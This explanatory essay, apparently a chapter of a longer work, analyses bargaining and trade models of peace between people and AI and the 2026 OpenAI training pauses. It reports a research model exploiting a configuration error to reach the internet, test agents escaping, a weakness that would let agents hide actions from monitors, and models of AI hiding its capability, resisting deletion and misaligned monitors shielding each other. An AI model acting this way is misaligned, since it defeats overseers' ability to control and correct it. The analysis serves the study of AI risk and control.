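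Experienced doctors who have become rusty can presumably recover their skills with practice. Recovery would take much longer if new doctors had never learned to work without AI, because eventually nobody would be left to teach them. A 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, also in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, found that novice programmers who used AI worked faster but developed less skill. So people could become more vulnerable for a generation even if no working professional lost any ability.

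For now, AI systems depend on people much more than people depend on them. Giving up AI would cause people real but bearable losses, while AI systems could not keep running without people.

### What the pauses of 2026 showed

This advantage is useful only if people can stop. OpenAI did so twice within a few months. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had involved "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes outside experts who thought the investigation of the attack had probably used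 $4 million to $15 million of computing, which does not include the cost of the pause.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after blocking the models' internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This second pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

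A leading developer can therefore still halt its most important work at short notice and survive. But Fortune reports that OpenAI kept working on its customer products during the August pause. The pauses delayed future models, so most people who relied on existing ones would hardly have noticed. Withdrawing those existing models would meet far more resistance. OpenAI's pause was also voluntary and short. A company that stopped alone for a year might lose much of its business to competitors, which helps explain why Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause development.

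The pauses also showed that developers already rely on AI to control AI. In September, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its defences, and the agents found flaws that allowed them to escape and reach the internet. In August it had written that it expected models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at a time on its main internal platform that month. An automated monitor checked all their actions, and staff reviewed only about 50 of the most serious cases a week.

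These systems can fail. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. If people can't tell what AI systems are doing without help from other AI systems, people may fail to use their leverage in time, even while AI systems still depend on them.

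### How AI could affect trade between states

AI might also weaken peace between states, even if no AI system ever had goals of its own. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe one way this could happen in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which presents several scenarios in which nearly everyone dies. In this scenario, states need less from abroad because robots take over much of mining, manufacturing, farming and defence, and cheap solar power replaces some imported energy. Some governments give up trade even where it would be more efficient, because they want to be self-reliant. Each state comes to see the others as expendable and expects them to see it the same way, so they all prepare for war. They program drones to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a red line, and a chain of counterattacks grows into a global war.

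Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility, without estimating how likely it is. Existing research gives a rough idea of how much losing trade would matter. Feng and colleagues found that doubling trade reduces the chance of a dispute between states by 30 per cent. If halving trade undid such a reduction, the yearly chance of a dispute between states less than 1,000 kilometres apart would rise from about 4.5 to 6.4 per cent. This is a serious increase, but automated retaliation causes most of the deaths in the scenario.

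A general decline in trade might not raise the risk. Self-sufficient states would trade less with everyone. Martin and colleagues calculated that nearby states would have had fewer disputes in 2000 if all trade had stayed at its 1970 level, but Ito failed to reproduce their main result, so this calculation is uncertain too.

So far, AI has made some states more dependent on others, above all on Taiwan for chips. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Their other concerns have little to do with trade and fit the bargaining model well. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so each government might overestimate its chance of winning. And if one country's AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, its rival could lose relative power much faster than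 it would through ordinary differences in economic growth.

They doubt that either country would start a preventive war under present conditions, because both have nuclear weapons and officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would be greater if one side could see that the other's systems were improving at runaway speed. They also say AI could make peace easier by reducing scarcity, helping to monitor arms control agreements, or allowing governments to make binding commitments. Binding commitments would deal directly with a rising state's inability to promise that it will keep today's terms.

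In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, technology companies become self-sufficient. Their robots mine the materials and build the factories needed to make more robots, until the companies can expand without outside customers. Governments feel threatened but can't agree on what to do, and employees grow more loyal to their companies than to their countries. Fighting breaks out between companies and governments, and one company releases a lethal pathogen. The robots have no goals of their own, and the danger comes from owners who no longer need anyone else.

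## The argument that trade would keep peace between people and AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems about as capable as people should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. In their view, a system that could profit from trading with people would have a reason not to fight them, because it could lose that trade. Companies already have these rights, and the argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

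### Why both sides would attack without rights

The argument concerns AI systems that have some goals people don't share, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. People could switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one could defeat them whatever they did.

Suppose an AI system shares 40 per cent of the goals of the company that owns it, and a replacement would share 80 per cent. The company has good reason to delete or retrain the first system, and the law allows it. A system that foresees this has reason to resist, but it would have to disable the police and the army as well as the company, since they would take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein add that the company keeps the benefit of shutting the system down, while everyone shares the risk that it retaliates.

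They represent the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to disempower the other for good, or leaves the other alone:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

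The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. This order follows from assuming that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that striking first gives a large advantage, and that war is most destructive when both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game.

The payoff of 5,000 for a victorious AI doesn't fit the present, since a system that defeated people today would soon lose its electricity. The dilemma arises only once AI systems can run power stations and chip factories themselves, or can force people to do it. But a system that could manage without people would have less to gain from trading with them, which makes the rest of the argument harder to defend.

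Threatening to punish AI systems would not solve the dilemma, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that protecting AI systems from deletion and retraining would be enough. Suppose people exploit a protected system and it submits, which gives the AI 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement could work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, with only 3,999 to share. People would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, since whatever it gives the AI comes out of their own share.

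### Many small trades instead of one large promise

Two sides in this position would both like a contract not to attack each other, but no court could enforce it, because a successful attack might leave no court and nobody to bring the case.

Courts can enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's trading game, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep a bargain. Without a contract, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets nothing, so neither side trades and each gets 1. With a contract, a court makes the cheat pay damages, which reduces the payoff from cheating to 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

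The other two rights make the contracts worth having. Without property rights, an owner or a government could take whatever the AI had earned. The right to sue for harm matters because, if people could destroy an AI system whenever they liked, their offers would amount to threats.

An attack is worth 5,000 and a single trade only 3, but the two sides can go on trading, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that self-interest would then keep both sides peaceful, and they cite the research on trading states, Indian ports and Israeli voters in support.

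### How much the future has to count

The figure of 1,667 treats a trade years from now as worth as much as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that they ignore discounting, and that including it would generally just mean more rounds. This is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each side gives the next trade a weight of $d$ relative to the current one, then endless trade is worth

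$$3 + 3d + 3d^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-d}$$

Endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if $d$ is above 0.9994. If $d$ is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so peace is worth less than attack however many rounds are added.

How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade and how much they gain each time. If they trade once a day, a weight of 0.9994 on the next trade implies a weight of about 0.80 on a trade a year away, which a moderately patient party would meet. If they trade once a month, the weight on a trade a year away must be above 0.99. The requirement also rises as the gain per trade falls:

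| Gain per trade | Minimum weight on the next trade | Minimum weight on a trade a year away, if they trade daily |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.9994 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.9998 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.99994 | 0.98 |

The weight $d$ has to reflect both impatience and the chance that trade will end. A perfectly patient AI system that saw a one in 1,000 chance of each trade being the last would have a $d$ of 0.999, which is too low. A system that expected to replace human work within a few years might therefore have little reason to wait, even while it profited from trade.

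The model also wrongly counts past trades as a reason not to attack. A side that attacks successfully always ends with a total of 5,000, as if it had lost everything it earned before. In the three-round version in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, each trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. Trading three times brings 12, while in the model trading twice and then attacking brings only 10. If the attacker kept the 8 it had already earned, it would have 18. An AI system that had bought computers with its earnings would presumably still have many of them after a war, so it would compare the attack only with the trades still to come.

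Under this argument, trade keeps the peace only if both sides always expect a long future of it. If they knew which round of trade would be the last, each would do better by attacking in that round. Each would foresee this and attack one round earlier, and by the same reasoning they would end up attacking in the first round. Salib and Goldstein concede in another footnote that peace requires a game with no fixed end.

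The model underestimates the value of peace in one respect. Two sides that leave each other alone get 3,000 each without any trade, presumably because each can use its own resources, but the version with trade leaves this out. If each side kept that 3,000 while trading, trade would have to add only 2,000 to match a successful attack. That would take 667 trades, or a $d$ above 0.9985. So the exact number of rounds isn't important. Peace is the better choice if the trade still to come is worth more than what an attacker could expect to take.

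### Why peace would still depend on trust

Even if endless trade is worth more than 5,000, attacking is still the best reply to an attack. Salib and Goldstein point out that their final game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both sides trade, and in the other, both attack. A side that wants peace may attack anyway if it fears the other is about to.

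Suppose peace is worth $V$ to each side, and each thinks the other will keep the peace with probability $q$. Trading is then worth $qV$, and attacking is worth $5{,}000q + 1{,}000(1-q)$. The table shows how sure each side must be before trading is the better choice:

| Value of peace | Minimum confidence that the other side will keep it |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 5,500 | 67% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
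| 10,000 | 17% |

Salib and Goldstein argue that rational players would choose peace, partly because peace is "risk dominant". In a game like this one, that means peace is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not. To meet this condition, peace must be worth more than 6,000, not just more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to far exceed 6,000, but they accept that peace is less secure if the payoffs are close together or if either side doubts that the other is rational.

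Their second reason for wanting a change in the law is that granting AI systems rights would show them that people intend to trade. Doing so would be most convincing early, while AI systems were still too weak to threaten anyone, because people would be paying for work they could have taken for nothing.

But Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that if AI systems did something terrifying, people would probably unite against them and set the AI systems' rights aside. An AI system could draw the same conclusion, and would then have less reason to rely on its rights in a crisis.

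### Why AI might hire people who are worse at everything

Trade can protect people only if they have something to sell. They could sell resources such as land, but only until AI systems had bought all they wanted. After that, trade would depend on human labour. Salib and Goldstein expect that AI systems will eventually be more efficient than people at every task the systems value, but think trade could continue even then because of comparative advantage.

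Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who charges her clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the work herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty takes twice as long.

The economist Noah Smith had already applied this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), where he called comparative advantage subtle but "incredibly powerful". An AI system can copy itself, so it isn't short of time in the way Alice is, but every copy needs chips to run on. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* also describes people as limited by time and AI as limited by computing power.

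Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could use robots to maintain its own servers, but the chips that controlled the robots would not be searching for primes. The system would do better to trade people something, perhaps a vaccine formula, for the maintenance. A more capable system might still make this trade, because its chip time would be even more valuable.

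This works only if the AI's scarcest resource is one that people don't also need. Suppose that a maintenance job takes an AI system one hour of chip time and 2 units of energy. A person doing the same job uses no chip time, but needs 10 units of energy for food, heating and transport. With invented prices, the costs are:

| | Price of an hour of chip time | Price of a unit of energy | Cost if the AI does the job | Cost of the person's energy |
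|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce | 100 | 1 | 102 | 10 |
| Energy is scarce | 1 | 20 | 41 | 200 |

When chips are scarce, both sides gain from any wage between 10 and 102. When energy is scarce, the person can't live on less than 200 and the AI won't pay more than 41. Salib and Goldstein say an AI in the second situation would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

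They hope that a very capable system would escape an energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, and be short of chips again. But chip factories also use energy, land and water. An AI system that wants more chips will need more of these too, unless something else limits production, such as the time it takes to build a factory. A chip shortage might therefore protect human work for years but not permanently.

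Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If cheaper chips let the AI in the example do the job for 8, it would pay a person at most 8, less than the 10 that person needs. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks while wages collapsed and most of the gains went to the owners of capital. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that the theory's simplifying assumptions don't hold in a world so different from the one it was made for.

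Smith argued only that people might always have plentiful, well-paid jobs, not that they certainly would. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he said that many readers had misunderstood him.

### Taking instead of trading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, objects that gains from trade do not stop a stronger party from taking what it wants. The theory of comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading. For example, Alice does better to hire Betty than to prepare her own tax return, but this assumes that she can't rob Betty.

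An example in Salib and Goldstein helps show when this objection holds. People and AI compete for resources worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of them, and each side has an even chance of winning. War is therefore worth 40 to each side on average. Suppose each side already holds 50, and trade is worth another 10 to each. Peace is then worth 60 to the AI, so it has no reason to attack.

If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, war is worth 72 to it and it prefers to attack. It would prefer to attack at any chance above 75 per cent. Without trade, that threshold would be 62.5 per cent, so trade does restrain the AI, but only while it has serious doubts about winning.

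If the AI's chance of winning was above 75 per cent, people could still keep the peace by giving up some of what they hold. An AI with a 90 per cent chance would accept 62 of the resources plus its 10 from trade. People would keep 38, far more than the 8 they could expect from a war. But if the AI was certain to win and war destroyed nothing, it would demand at least 90, and people could keep no more than 10. In this extreme case, only the value of their trade to the AI would protect people's share, and that share might be too small to live on.

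Salib and Goldstein accept that a strong enough system would take what people have instead of trading for it. But they think most systems, including some far more intelligent than people, would lose too much by attacking. So their disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about how soon AI systems could win without losing much, which economic theory can't settle.

### Why bargaining with AI could be harder than bargaining between states

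Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is more pessimistic than the article he wrote with Salib. He applies the bargaining model to AI systems about as powerful as humanity, and argues that private information and commitment problems would be worse between people and AI than between states.

People and AI would find it very hard to agree on who was likely to win a war. Nobody knows how to estimate a system's chance of winning from its test scores. There have been no wars between people and AI to learn from, and familiar weapons might not work. For example, a biological weapon can't infect software. Developers can't fully explain how their systems reach decisions, and the systems sometimes behave unexpectedly in new situations.

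Uncertainty alone need not cause a war, because both sides might be uncertain in the same way. But Goldstein thinks that people and AI may interpret the same evidence differently. He also expects many people to assume that AI will always be docile, and therefore feel sure of winning. Suppose that, in the example with resources worth 100, people are certain of victory and the AI thinks it has a 60 per cent chance. People then expect 80 from war and the AI expects 48, a total of 128, which is more than there is to divide. Trade worth 10 to each side lowers the least they would accept to 70 and 38, but the total is still 108. Trade would have to be worth at least 14 to each side to make a deal possible.

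People and AI systems would find it hard to commit to peace because AI systems may gain power quickly and in sudden jumps. More computing power tends to improve them, new abilities can appear unexpectedly, and they may learn to improve themselves. People might then want to attack while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein write that contract rights avoid this problem because trade benefits both sides. That doesn't follow, since the side gaining power may later be able to take most of the benefit. Their model can't represent this change because its payoffs are the same in every round.

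They want the law to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, partly to limit such shifts in power. But Goldstein lists self-improvement among the hardest subjects to compromise on. Even an agreement to allow a little of it would shift power slightly. People face the same difficulty if they ask for an off-switch, because a system that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute. Legal limits on AI might therefore have to be in place before AI systems are strong enough to bargain over them.

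A war between people and AI might also be hard to limit once it started. States have often stopped at a coastline or refrained from using nuclear weapons, because both sides recognised the limit and each could respond in kind if the other broke it. AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians to threaten in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein worries that a war would therefore become total. This mainly affects how terrible a war would be rather than how likely it is, because the prospect of more destruction also gives both sides more reason to settle.

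Goldstein still recommends property and contract rights for AI, but as one measure among several. He also suggests better tests of what AI systems can do, limits on how fast they improve, and a role for them in democratic politics. He considers giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

### What the authors concede about the most capable systems

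Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for a sufficiently powerful AI. Such a system could defeat people while losing almost nothing, so the likely losses would not deter it from war, and it might have no use for human work. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first systems that people consider for rights are already this powerful.

Salib and Goldstein think a system would need extraordinary power to reach this point, because it would have to win so quickly that people had no time to destroy the chips and factories it wanted. But they also concede that trade could fail to protect people from a weaker system, since an AI short of energy might gain nothing by keeping people alive.

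Rights could also help an AI system become powerful enough that it no longer needs peace with people. It might earn money, spend it on computing power and become steadily more capable, until people could no longer win a war they might have won earlier. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a war would have come anyway, so at worst rights delay it. This reply depends on their opening assumption that both sides would otherwise attack. If people could have kept control of the system without granting it rights, granting them would have created a new danger.

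They think such cases would be rare, because a system that needed only money to become dangerous could probably get it by persuading people to help, so it was never really under control. This is plausible for some systems, but persuading people secretly is harder than earning money legally and would give the owner more chances to notice and stop it.

To reduce the danger, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private. Systems with property might have to record how they used their computing power and show the records to regulators. Penalties would depend on how much power a violation could give a system, even if the violation had done no harm yet.

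People could also give AI systems more to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems took over. Losing those chips would hurt AI systems much more than people, who do most of their computing on simpler hardware. The device would have to be hard for people to set off by mistake and hard for AI systems to disable before an attack.

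These measures would do nothing to keep human work valuable. Salib and Goldstein expect prices to show people which skills AI systems will pay for, and think AI systems might invest in technology that makes people more productive. But they worry that people may not be able to retrain fast enough, because a skill that once stayed useful for decades might lose its value in a few years.

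## What follows if AI stops needing people

People and AI could reach a peace that both preferred to war but that still left people worse off than before AI existed. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a bargaining model around this possibility. He asks whether mutualism, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, could last once AI was far more capable than people. He concludes that in the end it would last only if the AI cared enough about people.

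### Better than no deal, worse than before

In a bargain, a party can insist only on its outside option, which is what it would get without a deal. For people dealing with a very capable AI, this could be less than they have now, because without a deal the AI might fight them or just outbid them for land, energy and materials.

Suppose people's standard of living is 100 before AI and would fall to 50 without a deal. They would accept a deal that gives them 60, even though they would have been better off if nobody had built the AI.

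Most of the earlier bargaining examples compared a deal with fighting, which is the only comparison commercial peace theory requires. People who hope for a lasting partnership with AI usually also expect to be better off than before AI arrived. Mohseni tests this claim, but does not argue that life before AI is the right standard for judging who should get what.

### What an indifferent AI would leave to people

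In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and people get a share $x$. AI also makes people's resources more productive, by a factor of $s$. Mohseni calculates people's standard of living as $1 - e^{-sx}$, which rises with their share, though each increase adds less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and $s$ was 1, so their standard of living was $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. To get back to that level, they need a share of $1/s$, which is a quarter if AI makes their resources four times as productive.

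The AI's independence, $\theta$, is the fraction of its output that it could produce without people. To benefit from working with people, the AI must leave them enough to maintain their labour and institutions. We assume this upkeep takes less than the $1/s$ they need to be as well off as before.

Now take an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Cooperation adds a fraction $1 - \theta$ of its full output, so it will give up at most that fraction of the resources. Both sides can do better than they would without each other only if

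$$\frac{1}{s} < 1 - \theta$$

With $s = 4$, people need a quarter of the output to regain their old standard of living, so the AI benefits from a deal that gives them this much only if its independence is below 0.75. An AI with an independence of 0.6 gains 40 per cent of its output from cooperation, so it still comes out ahead after giving people a quarter. At 0.9 it gains only 10 per cent, so it would lose by accepting such a deal.

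This condition does not depend on the AI's capability, meaning how much it can produce from a unit of resources. If the AI becomes ten times as capable, it produces ten times as much both with people's help and without it. A very capable AI that still needed people could therefore be a better partner than a much weaker one that did not.

People also have leverage if they can hurt the AI when talks fail. Let $\gamma$ be the output they could destroy, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. An indifferent AI would then leave people as well off as before only if $1/s < 1 - \theta + \gamma$. With $s = 4$ and independence $\theta = 0.9$, people would have to be able to destroy more than 15 per cent of that maximum output. If the AI were fully independent ($\theta = 1$), the threshold would rise to 25 per cent.

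This leverage may shrink as AI improves. If people can destroy 25 units of output, that is 25 per cent of what an AI produces when it makes 100 units, but only 2.5 per cent when it makes 1,000. Mohseni also points out that a relationship based only on threats is not a mutualism, because the AI would be better off without people. Such an AI would have good reason to look for a way to remove the threat.

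Even an AI that needs people may not treat them well. If it can dictate the terms, it gives them only their outside option, or their upkeep if that is more. Suppose $s$ is 4 and people would lose half their old standard of living if talks failed. They would accept about 9.5 per cent of the resources, although they need 25 per cent to be as well off as before. This could happen even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

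Mohseni tried about 16,000 combinations of assumptions. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but an indifferent AI agreed to one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

Comparative advantage does not remove the problem. It guarantees only that people add something, but in this model what they add has to be worth more than the share they need.

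### How much alignment people would need

If an AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear from people, it will leave them as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents alignment by a number, $\alpha$, which is the weight the AI puts on people's standard of living. It puts the remaining weight, $1 - \alpha$, on its own goal. If its capability is $\kappa$, the alignment it needs is at least

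$$\frac{\kappa / s}{\kappa / s + 0.63}$$

Suppose $s$ is 4 and capability is 10. Leaving people a quarter of the resources reduces the AI's output by 2.5 units and gives people a standard of living of 0.63. With an alignment of 0.8, the AI counts its own loss as 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 and people's gain as 0.8 × 0.63, which is slightly more than 0.5, so sharing is just worthwhile. At a capability of 100, the loss is 25 units, and the AI needs an alignment of about 0.975 for sharing to be worthwhile.

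This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. An AI that can dictate the terms needs somewhat more alignment:

| Capability | Productivity of people's resources ($s$) | Share people need | Minimum alignment | Alignment needed if the AI dictates terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 4 | 25% | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 100 | 1% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

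The third row shows why economic growth might help. If AI made people's resources 100 times as productive, people would need only 1 per cent of them, and the minimum alignment would fall to about 0.61. Mohseni accepts that growth reduces the resources needed to satisfy people, but an AI that cares nothing for them would still rather keep the 1 per cent. He also doubts that people's needs can keep shrinking, because people will always require some land, food and energy. If their needs stop shrinking while capability continues to grow, the minimum alignment rises again, as in the last row.

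The exact figures mean little, because there is no natural way to compare a unit of an AI's output with a unit of human welfare. If we measured output in units ten times as large, the 0.975 in the second row would become 0.80. Mohseni therefore relies only on the trend that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

That trend depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, extra resources become more and more valuable to it relative to their value to people. His formulas nearly guarantee this, because people's standard of living can never exceed 1 however rich they become, whereas the AI's output can grow without limit. About 42 per cent of his combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the AI's goal grew in value with its capability, and none did when it didn't.

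An AI with a modest goal might be much safer, but people may want the power to correct it as well as a comfortable life. Suppose control makes up 30 per cent of what people care about and the AI can dictate the terms. The more likely people are to use their control to correct the AI, the more aligned it must be before it will accept that control. It needs an alignment of up to 0.25 if the probability of correction is 0.1, and up to 0.75 if the probability is 0.9.

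Mohseni proves what follows from his definitions. He explicitly assumes that more capable AI will need people less, bargain harder, do people more harm if talks fail and have less to fear from people. The assumption that AI will need people less matters most. It seems plausible in the long run, but capability and independence can evidently grow at very different speeds. In 2026, AI did much of the work in AI research but still could not keep running without people.

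### Whether alignment would last

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems all the time, so alignment in today's systems may not survive in later ones. Mohseni considers a population of AI systems that spread faster the more resources they keep. Aligned systems are at a disadvantage because they give some of their resources to people.

Suppose aligned systems leave people 25 per cent of their resources and misaligned systems leave them nothing. If monitors catch 60 per cent of the misaligned systems and take half of what those systems have, misaligned systems lose 30 per cent on average. That is more than aligned systems give up, so the misaligned ones die out. If monitors catch only 40 per cent, the average loss falls to 20 per cent and misaligned systems take over.

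The danger is greater if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, since misaligned monitors may not report other misaligned systems. If the monitors would catch 60 per cent of cases when all of them were aligned, misaligned systems take over the population once they make up more than a sixth of it. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, so the worry is not only theoretical. For now, though, companies mostly decide which systems to copy, and they give little weight to resources that a system has kept for itself. A developer that retires a misaligned system imposes a penalty in Mohseni's sense.

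### Halting early and appearing weak

People who expect a worse bargain later have reason to stop AI development while they can. In Mohseni's two-period version of the commitment problem, they can halt development and keep their current terms, or let it continue and bargain again with a more capable and more independent AI.

In his numerical example, the AI's capability rose from 2 to 100 between the periods. When the AI was indifferent to them, people halted in 65 per cent of the cases he tried, even though a later deal would have left both sides better off. When alignment was 0.8, they halted in 86 per cent. Partial alignment made these halts more common because it gave people a better deal in the first period, and so more to lose. The wasteful halts disappeared only when alignment rose above about 0.995.

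A credible promise about the later terms would also prevent halts, since people halt only because they expect to get less. But the promise would have to bind an AI that may later be clever enough to escape it.

People also need to know when to halt an AI, and a capable one has reason to hide its ability from them. Suppose that being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it, and that testers catch 60 per cent of the systems that hide what they can do. If the AI shows its ability, people halt it and it gets nothing. If it appears weak, it has a 40 per cent chance of continuing, which is worth 40 on average, so it will hide its ability as long as the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 40. Mohseni notes that researchers have already got language models to underperform deliberately on such tests.

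An aligned system that valued its own continuation would also hide its ability, so hiding is not evidence of bad intentions. The result holds only if highly capable systems are rare enough that people still trust those that look weak. It also assumes that the tests reveal capability but not alignment. An aligned system that could prove its alignment might do better to reveal its ability. Mohseni recommends against basing a decision to halt on capability alone.

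### Which people would keep their leverage

People do not bargain as one party, and an AI may need only a few of them. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy an essential input from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal. Suppose ten countries can make the chips an AI needs. The chips are worth 100 to the AI, and each country would accept as little as 5 for them. Any country that asked for 50 would lose the sale to one that asked for 49, and so on down to 5. The AI's need for chips does not help the countries that make them unless they act together.

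Competition between AI systems helps people. If several systems compete for the same human partners, they bid up the price until people get the full value of their cooperation. But this value is only $1 - \theta$ of an AI's output, so it disappears as AI becomes independent. Copies of one model also might not bid against each other.

The people who control a chokepoint therefore hold the leverage. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs. Until the AI's independence exceeds about 0.92, this group stays better off than before AI, even if the AI gives no weight to its welfare. For the rest of the population to be better off, alignment must be at least 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9.

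Mohseni assumed that the majority would bargain less effectively and lose more if talks failed. If the majority had the small group's advantages instead, it would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The example shows how much these disadvantages matter, but not how likely they are. In the example, the majority also depends on how the small group chooses to treat it.

### States and companies that no longer need people

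The same problem could arise if AI remained an obedient tool. The other party in the bargain would then be the people who controlled it, and $\alpha$ would measure how much they cared about everyone else.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. People steer economies and governments deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. These institutions also serve people because they can't run without them, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, households would earn less from their labour, and firms would have less reason to produce what households wanted.

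Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI could fill all these roles, a government could neglect its citizens at less risk to itself. Competition with other countries would push even a reluctant government to replace people, since it might fall behind if it kept them in these roles.

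Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Under Mohseni's basic model, relative disempowerment would count as a success if people were richer than before AI.

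If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need. But they then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes, which makes their interdependence very unequal.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one for not explaining how they would come about. One gap is why voters would not act while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of those profits on influencing policy and public opinion. They may well do so, but that does not show that they would succeed.

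Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, look for evidence in countries that depend on oil and mineral revenue. A government that taxes its people's work has reason to build schools and courts, because productive citizens pay more tax, while one that can sell oil has less reason to. Drago and Laine expect labour-replacing AI to have the same effect on governments and companies, but more strongly, because AI can also replace the people an oil state still needs to guard and run it.

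The evidence is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. *The Intelligence Curse* cites work by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

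Norway did better still. It has saved more than $1.7 trillion of its oil money, or over $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil.

In Mohseni's framework, Omanis benefited because they could harm their ruler, and Norwegians because they had already built institutions. Drago and Laine doubt that a threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. They think strong democratic institutions might work, but that few countries have them. Norway is also an imperfect guide because no oil state has ever been fully independent of its people. Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the government.

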